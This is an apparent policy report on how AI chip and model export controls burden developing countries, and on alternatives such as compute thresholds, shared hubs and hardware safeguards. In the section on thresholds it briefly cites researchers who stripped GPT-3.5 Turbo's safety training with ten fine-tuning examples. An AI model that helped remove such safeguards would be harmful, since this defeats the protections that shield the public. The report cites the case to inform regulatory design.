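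Hosted models have often been better than open ones in African languages. In 2024 David Adelani and colleagues tested both kinds with *IrokoBench*, and the best open model reached 63% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4o, though both are now old. All the models did worse in African languages than in English. Hosted models can also cost more to use in some languages, because customers pay by the token and a model may split the same sentence into many more tokens in one language than in another. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues at Oxford found differences of up to 15 times in 2023. OpenAI has since reduced the problem, and said that GPT-4o needed 3.5 times fewer tokens for Telugu than its predecessor.

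Data protection is a harder constraint for hospitals and ministries. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. Kenya's data protection law requires a patient's consent and proof of adequate protection before anyone processes health data abroad, and Indonesia generally requires public bodies to keep their data in the country. A provider could meet such rules by running its model in a local data centre. But the June order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so a server in Jakarta would not have kept Fable 5 available there.

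## Is the burden on developing countries unfair?

The controls impose losses on people who are not their targets, such as the Brazilian universities that now need chip licences and the Kenyan customers who lost Fable 5 in June. Several scholars and commentators argue that losses of this kind are unjust. Their argument has four premises:

- The controls reduce developing countries' access to AI.
- Access to AI matters for development.
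- The countries that lose access did not create the risk that the controls address.
- Those countries had no say in the rules.

They conclude from these premises either that the controls are unjust or that the countries imposing them owe the others compensation. The second claim is weaker, since it would let the controls stay if someone made up for the damage.

### Who makes the argument

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a paper by two Berkeley researchers, criticises American policy for treating the compute behind an AI system as the measure of its danger. It argues that the resulting rules ration access by wealth and alliances, without evidence that the excluded countries are dangerous. It calls the effect on developing countries "enforced technological underdevelopment", because the rules make them rent AI from companies in rich countries. The paper bases this conclusion on the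 design of the rules and does not measure any lost research or income.

Javed (2025), in *Why Trump's New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South*, calls the problem "weaponized dependence". Javed, a researcher at a strategic studies centre in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, wrote the essay for Tech Policy Press after the White House published a plan to export American AI to "allies and partners" while blocking Chinese technology. The essay argues that poorer countries will probably lose cheap Chinese products without gaining much American help. It also notes that a country can suddenly lose AI that took years to deploy, and the order of June 2026 later showed how quickly that could happen.

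The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* bases the argument on political philosophy, using the work of Aaron James, Laura Valentini and Charles Beitz. Danish, in a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warns that poorer countries may be confined to supplying data and cheap labour to the AI industry. This supports the premise about development, but the paper is about dependence in general, and Danish's views are not necessarily the Centre's.

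### Whether the controls reduce access

Participants in a workshop described in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) said that high capital costs and export restrictions together shut the Global South out of AI. In the poorest countries, cost explains much more of this exclusion than export restrictions do. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth* (2026) puts low-income countries' share of the world's data-centre capacity in mid-2025 at less than 0.1%. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites an estimate that Africa has under 1% of AI compute, and says African researchers rely on occasional grants of cloud credit. Most African countries could buy chips without a licence when these shortages arose.

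The answer is less clear for middle-income countries. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examined what Brazil and Mexico would need to train their own models. Every option it considered used far fewer than 50,000 chips, roughly the national limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, so export law was not an obstacle. The study found that inefficient hardware raised costs too much and that larger clusters would need expensive electricity grid upgrades.

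Because of the November rule, the legal part of that finding no longer holds for Brazil, where a buyer may need a licence for a single server. Mexico is not on the list, so the finding still holds there. The premise is therefore true of specific buyers in specific countries, but the claim that the controls have locked out the Global South as a whole is an exaggeration.

### What AI is worth to poorer countries

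Economists usually estimate AI's effect on growth by multiplying a few quantities. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, a paper by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), apply this method to sub-Saharan Africa:

productivity gain = Σ (sector weight × exposure × adoption × saving)

GDP gain ≈ productivity gain / (1 – s)

Exposure is the share of a sector's tasks that AI can affect, adoption is the share of firms or workers that use it, and saving is how much AI cuts the cost of those tasks. The weight is the sector's output relative to GDP, and s is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital. The second line adds the extra investment that higher productivity attracts. In an economy with one sector of weight 1, where AI could affect 10% of tasks, 10% of firms used it and it cut the cost of those tasks by 20%, the productivity gain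 would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%.

That is the IMF team's estimate for sub-Saharan Africa over ten years under current conditions, compared with about 1% in Europe. With the extra investment, GDP would be 0.4% higher. If adoption spread quickly and AI proved useful in more sectors, productivity could rise by 2.1% and GDP by about 4%.

Even the tenfold range understates the uncertainty. The method leaves out new inventions that AI might enable. It also assumes that AI saves about a third as much in agriculture as in other sectors, although the same paper reports that advice sent to farmers' phones has already raised yields and incomes by more than 10% in some projects. Agriculture employs much of the region's workforce, so assuming larger savings there would raise the total considerably. For the United States, the World Bank finds published estimates between 0.07 and about 1 percentage point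 of extra productivity growth a year. It knows of few studies of developing countries, and those mostly find much smaller gains.

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that growth gains from AI in advanced economies could be more than double those in low-income ones, and that better preparation and access would probably not close the gap. The Bank for International Settlements' *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) finds that the gains depend heavily on infrastructure, skills and institutions.

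The World Bank is more hopeful about what AI can do in particular services. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Rori gave pupils nearly a year's worth of extra learning for as little as US$5 each. According to the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), AI could substantially raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. It also reports that automation threatens a far smaller share of jobs in developing economies.

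Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. If Gill is right, limits on very large chip orders would do them little harm, but limits on small open-weight models could do a great deal. However, developers often make good small models by distilling large ones, as AI Singapore did, so the supply of small models depends partly on access to large ones.

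Fairness depends on how much of AI's value the controls take away, which none of these studies estimates. As a rough guide, the IMF formula implies that if controls cut adoption by a tenth in every sector, the gain from AI would also fall by a tenth. In an economy of US$125 billion, about the size of Kenya's, the loss after ten years would be US$50 million a year under current conditions and US$500 million a year in the high-adoption case. The one-tenth cut is an assumption, and it is probably too high for most African countries today.

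Other obstacles, such as power cuts, cost developing countries more than these restrictions do. Schindler and colleagues report that 78% of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have regular power cuts, which cost them an average of 8.4% of annual sales. Anyone who wanted to help these countries benefit from AI would fix the electricity supply first. But these obstacles do not excuse an unnecessary restriction, since a buyer who already faces several can still object to another.

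### Who created the risk

Some of the affected countries probably contributed to the risk. Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia had been major hubs for compute that was rented by Chinese laboratories or bound for China. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard. Host governments approved the data centres, and the owners profited from Chinese customers.

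The premise is therefore weak for companies that rented large numbers of chips to Chinese laboratories but strong for the universities, hospitals and small firms that need the same licences.

Restricting countries that have done nothing wrong is not necessarily unfair, however. A health authority may quarantine a traveller for having sat beside an infected passenger. Public-health ethicists generally accept this if the quarantine prevents serious harm and goes no further than necessary, and if the public provides support to the traveller. The same conditions can be applied to the controls.

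Gupta and Reddie doubt that the controls prevent the harm. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of weights, on chips about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, and that a Chinese dataset for recognising parts of American and allied warships can be used without a frontier model. These examples support their argument for weapons that find targets, but they are weaker evidence about hacking, where general ability does seem to matter. The strongest closed models did much better than Kimi K3 in government hacking tests this summer.

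Some restrictions clearly go further than necessary, such as the presumption against letting a Haitian hospital buy an H200. Gupta and Reddie note that Washington agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s in return for a share of the revenue. It is hard to see how a security concern that the government set aside for China could justify refusing the hospital. The rules also provide no support for foreign buyers whose purchases are delayed or refused.

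### Who had a say

It is largely true that developing countries have little say in these decisions. The World Bank finds that they are systematically underrepresented in international AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. Foreign governments may comment on the November chip rule, but it took effect before they could do so, and the June order on Fable 5 was issued without any consultation. Every UN member state can take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the Dialogue is a forum for sharing experience and discussing policy, and it cannot change American export law.

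Governments do not normally ask foreign customers for consent before they restrict exports. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to build up its own processing industry, against the objections of European buyers. If an export control were unjust without the consent of every affected country, Indonesia's ban would have been unjust too.

American chip controls reach further than Indonesia's nickel export ban. They apply to chips made in Taiwan and to sales between two companies inside Malaysia, whereas Indonesia claims no power over what two German companies do with its nickel. Developing countries' lack of a say is therefore a stronger objection to American rules on resale and rented compute in other countries than to a refusal to sell American goods.

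### When a loss becomes an injustice

James holds that trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part in it, and gives the example of strict patent and copyright rules that suit rich countries but deny poor ones the chance to catch up. The Cairo Review argues that restricting access to AI is unjust because it makes trade unfair in the same way. This is a reasonable objection to rules that restrict cheaper competitors, such as H.R. 8283, which would punish foreign developers, but not American ones, for breaking a contract clause. It is less persuasive against narrow security controls, which World Trade Organization rules allow in some circumstances.

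In work on coercion, Valentini argues that economic systems constrain people who never agreed to them, and that beyond some point this is incompatible with equal respect. The usual reply, that declining to sell something coerces nobody, holds for a company that stays out of a market but not for a government that threatens to penalize a Malaysian firm for reselling its own servers.

Beitz argues that economic interdependence creates duties to share resources fairly, and the essay compares AI infrastructure to energy or water. The comparison is imperfect because people have to make chips and models, at great expense, whereas oil occurs naturally. Duties to share are easier to defend for weights already published, since an additional user leaves no less for anyone else.

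The essay also objects to "balancing" justice against security, because a claim of justice may be strict, as a ban on torture is. It still accepts that security concerns are legitimate, and it asks powerful countries to limit restrictions to truly strategic technologies and check whether they work. Taken literally, its objection would go further and rule out any control that harmed an innocent country, however great the danger. The limits it actually asks for are close to the conditions for a quarantine, and under them the fairness of each control depends on evidence about that control.

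### Why poorer countries might gain most

The strongest argument against calling the burden unfair also concerns how harms are distributed. Countries with the weakest defences would suffer most from AI-assisted attacks, so they may gain most from limits on dangerous models.

Hackers stole US$81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016 by sending false payment orders from its computers, and they had tried to take almost US$1 billion. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a cyberattack. Governments with few security specialists take longer to find an intruder and repair their systems, and a model that made attacks cheaper would make more of these governments worth attacking.

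Low-income countries could suffer more than rich ones from a pandemic caused with the help of AI. At the end of 2021, a year after COVID-19 vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If someone used AI to design a more dangerous virus, these countries would probably wait longest for a vaccine again, and they would have fewer hospital beds in the meantime. Their people might therefore benefit more than Americans from a rule that stopped the release of a model able to help design such a virus.

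The burden of that rule could also be small. Most downloads of open language models are of small models, and the ones regulators worry about are usually far larger. A government could withhold the few most dangerous models and leave available almost everything that a clinic or school in Nairobi uses. This may change, because small models are improving quickly and may eventually gain abilities that only large ones have now.

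This argument supports some controls much better than others. Safety tests before release could prevent a dangerous model from spreading if Chinese developers also took part. Requiring a licence for a Brazilian university's first server does very little to protect against an engineered virus. Restrictions on hosted models can weaken poor countries' defences, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn. An organisation in Dhaka that cannot use Mythos 5 has to defend itself with a weaker model, while its attackers may be using stolen access or the best open model.

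Supporters also point out that the measures are aimed at China. That is a good answer to the charge that Washington wants to keep Africa poor, but not to a complaint about avoidable side effects. A government that knows its rule will harm bystanders has some duty to reduce the harm where it can easily do so.

Javed counts the loss of Chinese AI as a harm, but relying on it also has drawbacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did, though Washington has a stake in that finding. China's draft export catalogue would also let Beijing withhold the best future models, much as Washington withheld Fable 5.

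These costs are a reason to have several suppliers. The World Bank advises countries to buy AI from many places and make sure they can replace one product with another. A rule that removed Chinese open-weight models from the market would leave Uganda with fewer suppliers and make it more dependent on the rest. A long contract for a Chinese cloud service could also make it dependent, because the supplier can switch the service off. Schindler and colleagues report that Huawei has committed more than US$300 million to data centres and cybersecurity systems in Africa, and say that such investment increases choice but raises questions about strategic dependence.

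### The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

People who want to restrict a dangerous technology without excluding poorer countries from its benefits often cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the other parties to help them obtain it. Article VI commits all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

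Like nuclear material, chips are physical and hard to make, few suppliers control them, and inspectors could count them. Governments have linked computers to nuclear weapons before. According to the Cairo Review, the Pentagon opposed India's request for an American supercomputer in the 1980s because India had a nuclear weapons programme. In 1987 Washington licensed a mid-powered Cray, and India soon began building its own supercomputers.

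The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a nuclear-style bargain because it offered governments a higher chip limit in return for a security agreement, but the United States set the terms alone. The Diplomat described the rule as the start of a "two-tiered world order" and noted that a country's allowance would have been about half the number of chips in one data centre owned by the American company xAI. The nuclear treaty also has two tiers, but countries without weapons chose to sign it and received promises in exchange. No country has made such promises to the countries affected by the AI controls.

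The comparison fails in other ways:

- **Separating peaceful and dangerous uses.** Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. A model that helps a Kenyan bank find flaws in its software can help a thief find them too.
- **Copying.** Nobody can download uranium. Inspectors might keep track of large clusters of chips, but they could not keep track of copies of a published model.
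- **Limits on the strongest.** The nuclear powers at least promised to work towards disarmament. Amodei wants the American lead to be as large as possible, although he also proposes limits on how fast all companies improve their models.
- **Usefulness.** A country can do without nuclear power by generating electricity in other ways. Software companies, hospitals and schools might find it harder to do without AI if it becomes as important as its supporters expect.

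The treaty's record also gives reason for caution. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Many developing countries have complained that such controls undermine Article IV, and the nuclear powers have not disarmed. But the agency has helped many poorer countries use nuclear techniques to treat cancer, breed crops and control insects. The value of a similar promise for AI would depend on what suppliers delivered and whether they could cut off access whenever relations worsened.

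The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better match for today's chip controls than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its members are exporters who decide what others may buy. The nuclear comparison therefore supports the demand for compensation, but it gives little support to the idea that all controls are unjust. Most developing countries accepted unequal rules on nuclear weapons when they received something in return and had their own interest in stopping the weapons from spreading.

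### Which groups lose, and how good the evidence is

The evidence of a burden is strongest for companies that host data centres, because delays in shipments and credit are visible almost immediately. Thailand alone had attracted about US$22.6 billion of data-centre investment by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. But the companies that rented chips to Chinese laboratories have the weakest claim to be bystanders. Universities and start-ups have a stronger claim, but their losses are much harder to see.

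| Group | Controls that hurt it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre hosts | Chip licences and limits on rented compute | Strong for delays, such as halted shipments and stalled credit. The effect on growth is a forecast, at most 0.19 percentage points in Malaysia in 2027 according to CIMB |
| National AI projects | Limits on open-weight release; chip licences in the five listed countries | Strong that many projects depend on foreign weights. The harm from release limits is still a prediction |
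| Universities | Chip licences in the five listed countries and the embargoed ones | The legal barrier is certain, but nobody has measured lost research. In most of Africa, money and electricity run out first |
| Start-ups | Rules against distillation; customer checks at data centres | Weak and mostly indirect. H.R. 8283 is not law, and abandoned projects leave no record |
| Ordinary users | Orders that cut off hosted models | One clear case, lasting about 18 days, with little known damage |

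## Ways to control risk and keep access

Several of the burdens on poorer countries, such as the licence a Brazilian university needs for a single server, result from how governments wrote the controls rather than from the dangers the controls address. Governments could narrow such rules with little loss of security, or keep them and provide the lost access in another way.

### Thresholds for the largest developers

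Legislators can limit safety duties to models above a certain size, training cost or level of ability, as the European Union does for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Adapting a model takes far fewer operations. By the usual rule of thumb, fine-tuning Nigeria's N-ATLaS took about 2 × 10¹⁹, or 1/500,000 of the European threshold. Alibaba's extra training for SEA-LION version 4 took about 2 × 10²², or 1/500 of the threshold. Such thresholds therefore protect people's ability to download and adapt models, while the largest developers pay for the safety tests.

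European guidelines place duties on people who modify a model only if the change is significant, but small changes can also be dangerous. Gomes cites researchers who undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than US$0.20. The guidelines would not cover a change like this.

A threshold that stops the release of large models would also hurt small developers, because many good small models are distilled from large ones. A company could reduce the harm by keeping its large model closed and publishing a smaller one distilled from it, after testing the smaller one for dangerous abilities. Google already publishes its small Gemma models while keeping its Gemini models closed.

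### Distillation rules for large-scale deception

Maldonado's proposed definition of a distillation attack would require both account fraud and systematic extraction. A rule based on volume alone would work badly. Anthropic attributed about 400,000 exchanges to Xiaomi, while the academic dataset Bactrian-X contains about 3.4 million answers from ChatGPT. A limit of one million exchanges would therefore apply to the academics but not to Xiaomi. If the law also required fraud, legislators could set the limit at 100,000 without affecting researchers who used their own accounts.

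This would protect the distillation of hosted models at almost no cost to the public, since providers already pay to detect fraud. But a provider could still close an honest developer's account for breaking its terms.

A shared licence could fill that gap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), which reports proposals from an expert workshop, recommends learning from medicine, where companies have pooled patents and charged poorer countries less. AI companies could similarly give developers in poorer countries standing permission to train local-language models on the outputs of the companies' models. H.R. 8283 exempts distillation that the owner has authorised, so such a licence would protect developers even if the bill passed unchanged. The companies would lose sales, and nothing obliges them to take part.

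### Small chip orders and trusted operators

BIS could restore an exception for small chip orders with a much lower limit than the 2025 version, which would have allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year. Under that limit, a smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would have needed only six front companies. With a limit of 64 chips, the smuggler would need 157, and a university could still buy eight servers. Exporters could report these sales monthly, as they already do for American-owned buyers.

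The exception would protect buyers' ability to train and run models on chips they own, and exporters would pay for the paperwork. Its main weakness is that BIS would have to find false buyers among many small orders. It also would not help a Haitian hospital unless BIS extended it to countries under an arms embargo.

The 2025 rule included a programme under which BIS could vet a data-centre operator once and then let it import chips without separate licences. The November rule abolished that programme, according to Holland & Knight, but kept a similar arrangement for the United Arab Emirates. Chips sent there now need a licence unless the transaction involves only companies that BIS has approved in advance. BIS could draw up a list of approved companies for Indonesia and include larger local ones such as Lintasarta, which rents out H100s there.

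Approved operators would pay for audits and customer checks, and could then host open models for organisations that cannot afford their own chips. Small operators might find the audits too expensive, so the list of approved operators could protect established companies from competition. An operator's business would also depend on staying on the list. BIS could make either change before it finalises the November rule.

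### Safeguards inside the chip

Weights are easy to copy and chips are not, so Gomes wants governments to control how people use chips instead of restricting open models. The main proposal is a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Each AI chip would have a second processor in a tamper-proof casing, which would check that the chip's use followed agreed rules. It could prove that a training run had stayed below a certain number of operations without revealing the data or the weights. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

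- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved installations, so that nobody could secretly make more copies.
- Chips would report to a licensing authority at regular intervals, and a chip that missed its report would lose some of its abilities without shutting down.

If governments trusted these checks, they could let more countries have chips and open models. Chips could check their operating licences offline and renew them periodically, so the system could work where internet connections are poor. Gomes proposes that development banks and special funds pay for trials in health, farming and education. Regional bodies such as the African Union would verify the chips' records, so that rich countries did not do all the checking.

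The starting rules would not solve the problem that Gomes identifies. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute that it would fall far below any sensible limit for recording training runs. It is also hard to confine the strongest models to approved installations while publishing their weights, because anyone could run a downloaded copy on an older chip, and such chips will remain in use for years. The scheme would also need the cooperation of Nvidia and TSMC, and FlexHEG is still only a design.

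Gomes accepts that governments could abuse these controls to watch legitimate research or switch off a rival's computers. The proposed protection would require cryptographic signatures from several independent parties before anyone can restrict a chip, along with audited records and rules that expire unless renewed. Buyers in poorer countries would have good reason to insist on these safeguards after June 2026, when one letter from Washington was enough to withdraw Fable 5. The Chip Security Act now before Congress would introduce location checks without sharing control in this way.

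Confidential computing, a related technology already on sale, protects customers by keeping their data encrypted while a cloud company's machines process it. A Kenyan hospital, for example, could use a hosted model without letting the provider read its records. The extra cost can be too high for some markets, according to CNAS (2026), which suggests that American export finance could cover part of it. Most versions run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. In tests that Gomes cites, GPUs ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast on average, so confidential computing currently suits small models best.

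### The American export programme

The US government's main offer of access is the American AI Exports Program, now called American SI Exports. Groups of companies put together packages of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications, and American officials present the approved packages to foreign buyers. Buyers can take only some parts of a package. The Commerce Department received 78 applications by the end of June and approved 33 groups on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal.

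Approved groups get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal financing. They don't get an export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The buyer pays, possibly with a loan. The programme could protect buyers' access to hosted models and, where a package includes local servers, their ability to run models on their own chips.

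Commerce announced the approved groups on the day it released the new chip rule. A ministry in Jakarta can now wait for an ordinary licence or choose an approved American package with a faster review. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, foreign companies may join a group if they have no Chinese owners, so an Indonesian operator could benefit too. But the department presumes a package meets its American-content requirement if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American, which leaves little room for cheaper Chinese equipment.

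The programme has no list of priority countries. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) argued in June that the programme might therefore take credit for deals companies would have made anyway. The first project marketed under its name was a data centre in South Korea, a rich ally that already buys American technology. CNAS (2025) had recommended spending scarce public money on "swing markets", where companies invest less than American strategic interests would justify.

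Washington has also made separate agreements with rich partners. In November it agreed to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At US$30,000 each, even US$10 billion would buy about 330,000 H100s, nearly seven times the three-year limit the 2025 rule would have set for a middle-tier country. Countries like Ghana or Bolivia cannot buy enough chips to earn a similar agreement.

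### Carnegie's proposal for poorer markets

In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed a plan aimed at developing countries. It would concentrate American support on Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, and link new data centres to public services such as health and education. American agencies would offer cheaper loans and work with the World Bank, which authorised US$117.5 billion in 2024, compared with the US Export-Import Bank's US$8.4 billion. In return, the countries would cooperate on export controls, secure their data centres and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems.

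Two of the five countries, Brazil and Indonesia, now need licences for the chips these data centres would use. Carnegie also values American cloud services partly because Washington can restrict them when necessary. This power is useful to the United States but leaves the recipient exposed to another cut-off like the one in June.

Carnegie's idea for open models would also let people keep downloading them. Whenever a Chinese company published an open model, American companies would immediately publish one that was equal or slightly better. American developers would pay for this, and their releases would add little danger because a similar model would already be public. However, if Beijing stopped Chinese releases, the plan would no longer give American companies a reason to publish new models, just when other countries needed them most.

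### Shared compute and credits

Several countries could share one cluster instead of each buying its own. The Oxford workshop proposed that India host a hub on its national supercomputers, give partner countries credits to use it, and train their officials and developers. India has already done something similar for its own users through its national AI programme, which by late 2025 had arranged access to more than 38,000 GPUs from private companies at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (US$0.75) an hour.

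An African hub could be designed to avoid most of the American controls on rented compute. A hub in Nairobi with 700 H100s would have about 11.1 million TPP, below the 12 million threshold even if organisations from the eight African countries under an American arms embargo used all of it. It would also have to stay unconnected to other data centres and prevent any one restricted organisation from using more than half of its compute. The chips would cost US$21 million and need about 900 kilowatts of power.

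Such a hub would protect the ability to run downloaded models and to train models on rented chips. Member governments, development banks or donors would have to pay for it, and the members would have to agree on who could use it and when. A country that quarrelled with the host could lose access.

Credits are a simpler option, in which a donor or cloud company pays part of a developer's bill for using existing machines. At US$2.50 per chip per hour, a US$10,000 credit pays for a server of eight H100s for about three weeks, which is enough to fine-tune a small model but not to run a public service. Developers tend to build their software around the cloud provider's services, and they have to pay full price when the credit runs out.

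### The organisation in Shanghai

Twenty-nine countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July, including 10 African and 12 Asian countries, Brazil, Russia and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No Western country signed. Kenya, Ethiopia, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia are members, according to the newsletter AI Central's *China Plants The Flag*.

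Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded to lend money for development. WAICO mainly offers access to Chinese models, which developing countries already have. Any university can download Qwen, whether or not its government is a member. Membership would matter more if China adopted its draft export controls, because it has promised members easier exports.

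China's other pledges are modest. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* reported that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If these were split evenly among the 28 other members, each would get about 36 a year. China also plans to provide its Mazu weather-forecasting system to 30 countries over five years.

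China pays for these offers and expects influence in return. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, calls open models a way of "using technology to carry rules". He expects countries that adopt the models to eventually accept the technical standards that come with them. This may be too optimistic, since an Indonesian company can retrain a downloaded model and ignore Chinese standards. Such influence is more plausible with a whole data centre, which is harder to replace.

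### BRICS, New Delhi and the United Nations

In September, Xi went further at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies and proposed pooled compute, shared open models and joint training programmes. In principle, this would protect members' ability to download, adapt and train models, but they would still have to obtain the chips. A pool in Brazil would need an American licence for each shipment of advanced Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies are short of chips themselves. The Hindustan Times also objected in an editorial that models made under Chinese law must follow the Chinese state's aims.

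The editorial prefers an approach proposed by India and France, which combines independence from the big technology powers with democratic values, open infrastructure and privacy-protecting data sharing. It does not explain who would pay for the infrastructure. India's AI Impact Summit in February had already produced the New Delhi Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed. An accompanying charter promises wider access to basic AI resources but is voluntary, so it does not oblige companies to keep publishing weights or governments to approve chip licences.

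UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch of WAICO and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported. On 23 November he called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Such a framework could give poorer countries more say over the rules, but it would not provide chips or models unless governments added commitments to supply them.

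By early December, very little of this had become money or machines for poorer countries:

| Initiative | Promise or permission | Money or machines so far |
|---|---|---|
| American SI Exports | 33 approved packages and help with sales | A data-centre project in South Korea |
| American agreement with Qatar | Permission to export chips worth tens of billions of dollars | Qatar, a rich country, is the buyer |
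| WAICO | Training places, a weather system and easier technology exports | Chinese open models, already free to everyone |
| Xi's BRICS proposal | Pooled compute and shared models | None announced |
| New Delhi Declaration | Voluntary commitments on access | None required |
| India's national programme | Subsidised compute | More than 38,000 GPUs, for users in India |
| Guterres's call | A global framework within a year | None |

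### A national service in Ghana

Ghana has about 35 million people and can currently buy H100s without a licence. Suppose it wants a text-message service to answer questions about farming and health in Twi, Ewe and other local languages, but Chinese companies have stopped publishing new weights and BIS has begun requiring a licence for chips sold to Ghana.

The number of chips depends on the busiest hour:

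n = ⌈Q × a × h / (3,600 × r)⌉

A service that receives a million questions a day, with 300 tokens per answer and a tenth of the questions arriving in the busiest hour, needs nine H100s if each chip generates 1,000 tokens per second. Two servers with eight chips each would leave seven chips to spare. They could run a model with 27 billion weights, the size of SEA-LION v4.5.

| Item | Yearly cost |
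|---|---|
| 16 H100s at US$30,000 each, spread over five years | US$96,000 |
| 21 kilowatts of electricity at US$0.15 per kilowatt-hour | US$27,000 |
| Four engineers at US$40,000 each | US$160,000 |
| Total | US$283,000 |

The speed, electricity price and salaries are assumptions, and the total leaves out a generator, message charges and staff to check the answers. Renting the same chips would cost US$350,000 a year before salaries. A small hosted model at US$1 per million output tokens would cost about US$110,000, so price alone would not justify buying servers. Owning them would, however, keep patients' data in the country and keep the service running if a foreign government ordered a cut-off.

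Losing access to new Chinese weights would do little harm at first, because Ghana could keep its copy of Qwen or switch to Gemma. The service could add current pest warnings and vaccine schedules to each prompt, so the model would not need to know them. Training the model further on a billion tokens of local text would take the 16 chips about ten hours at 30% of their rated speed, though collecting that much good text in Twi and Ewe would take far longer. But after a few years, the model would handle speech, images and difficult questions much worse than newer models.

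The chip licence would hurt Ghana sooner. If officials took six months to approve it, Ghana could rent 16 H100s in Europe in the meantime for about US$173,000 and start by answering farming questions, which involve no patient data. If they refused, it could buy older chips below the control threshold, but it would need many more of them and more electricity. It could instead use a regional hub, and one with 700 chips could run more than 40 services of this size.

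An exception for orders of up to 64 chips would remove the licence problem with almost no downside for anyone. An American export package might shorten the wait, and the option to apply for a single deal would suit a project this small. Carnegie's plan for matching Chinese open models would not help, because there would be no new Chinese models to match. WAICO's training places might eventually provide some of the engineers, but Ghana would still have to pay their salaries, which are the largest cost in the budget.
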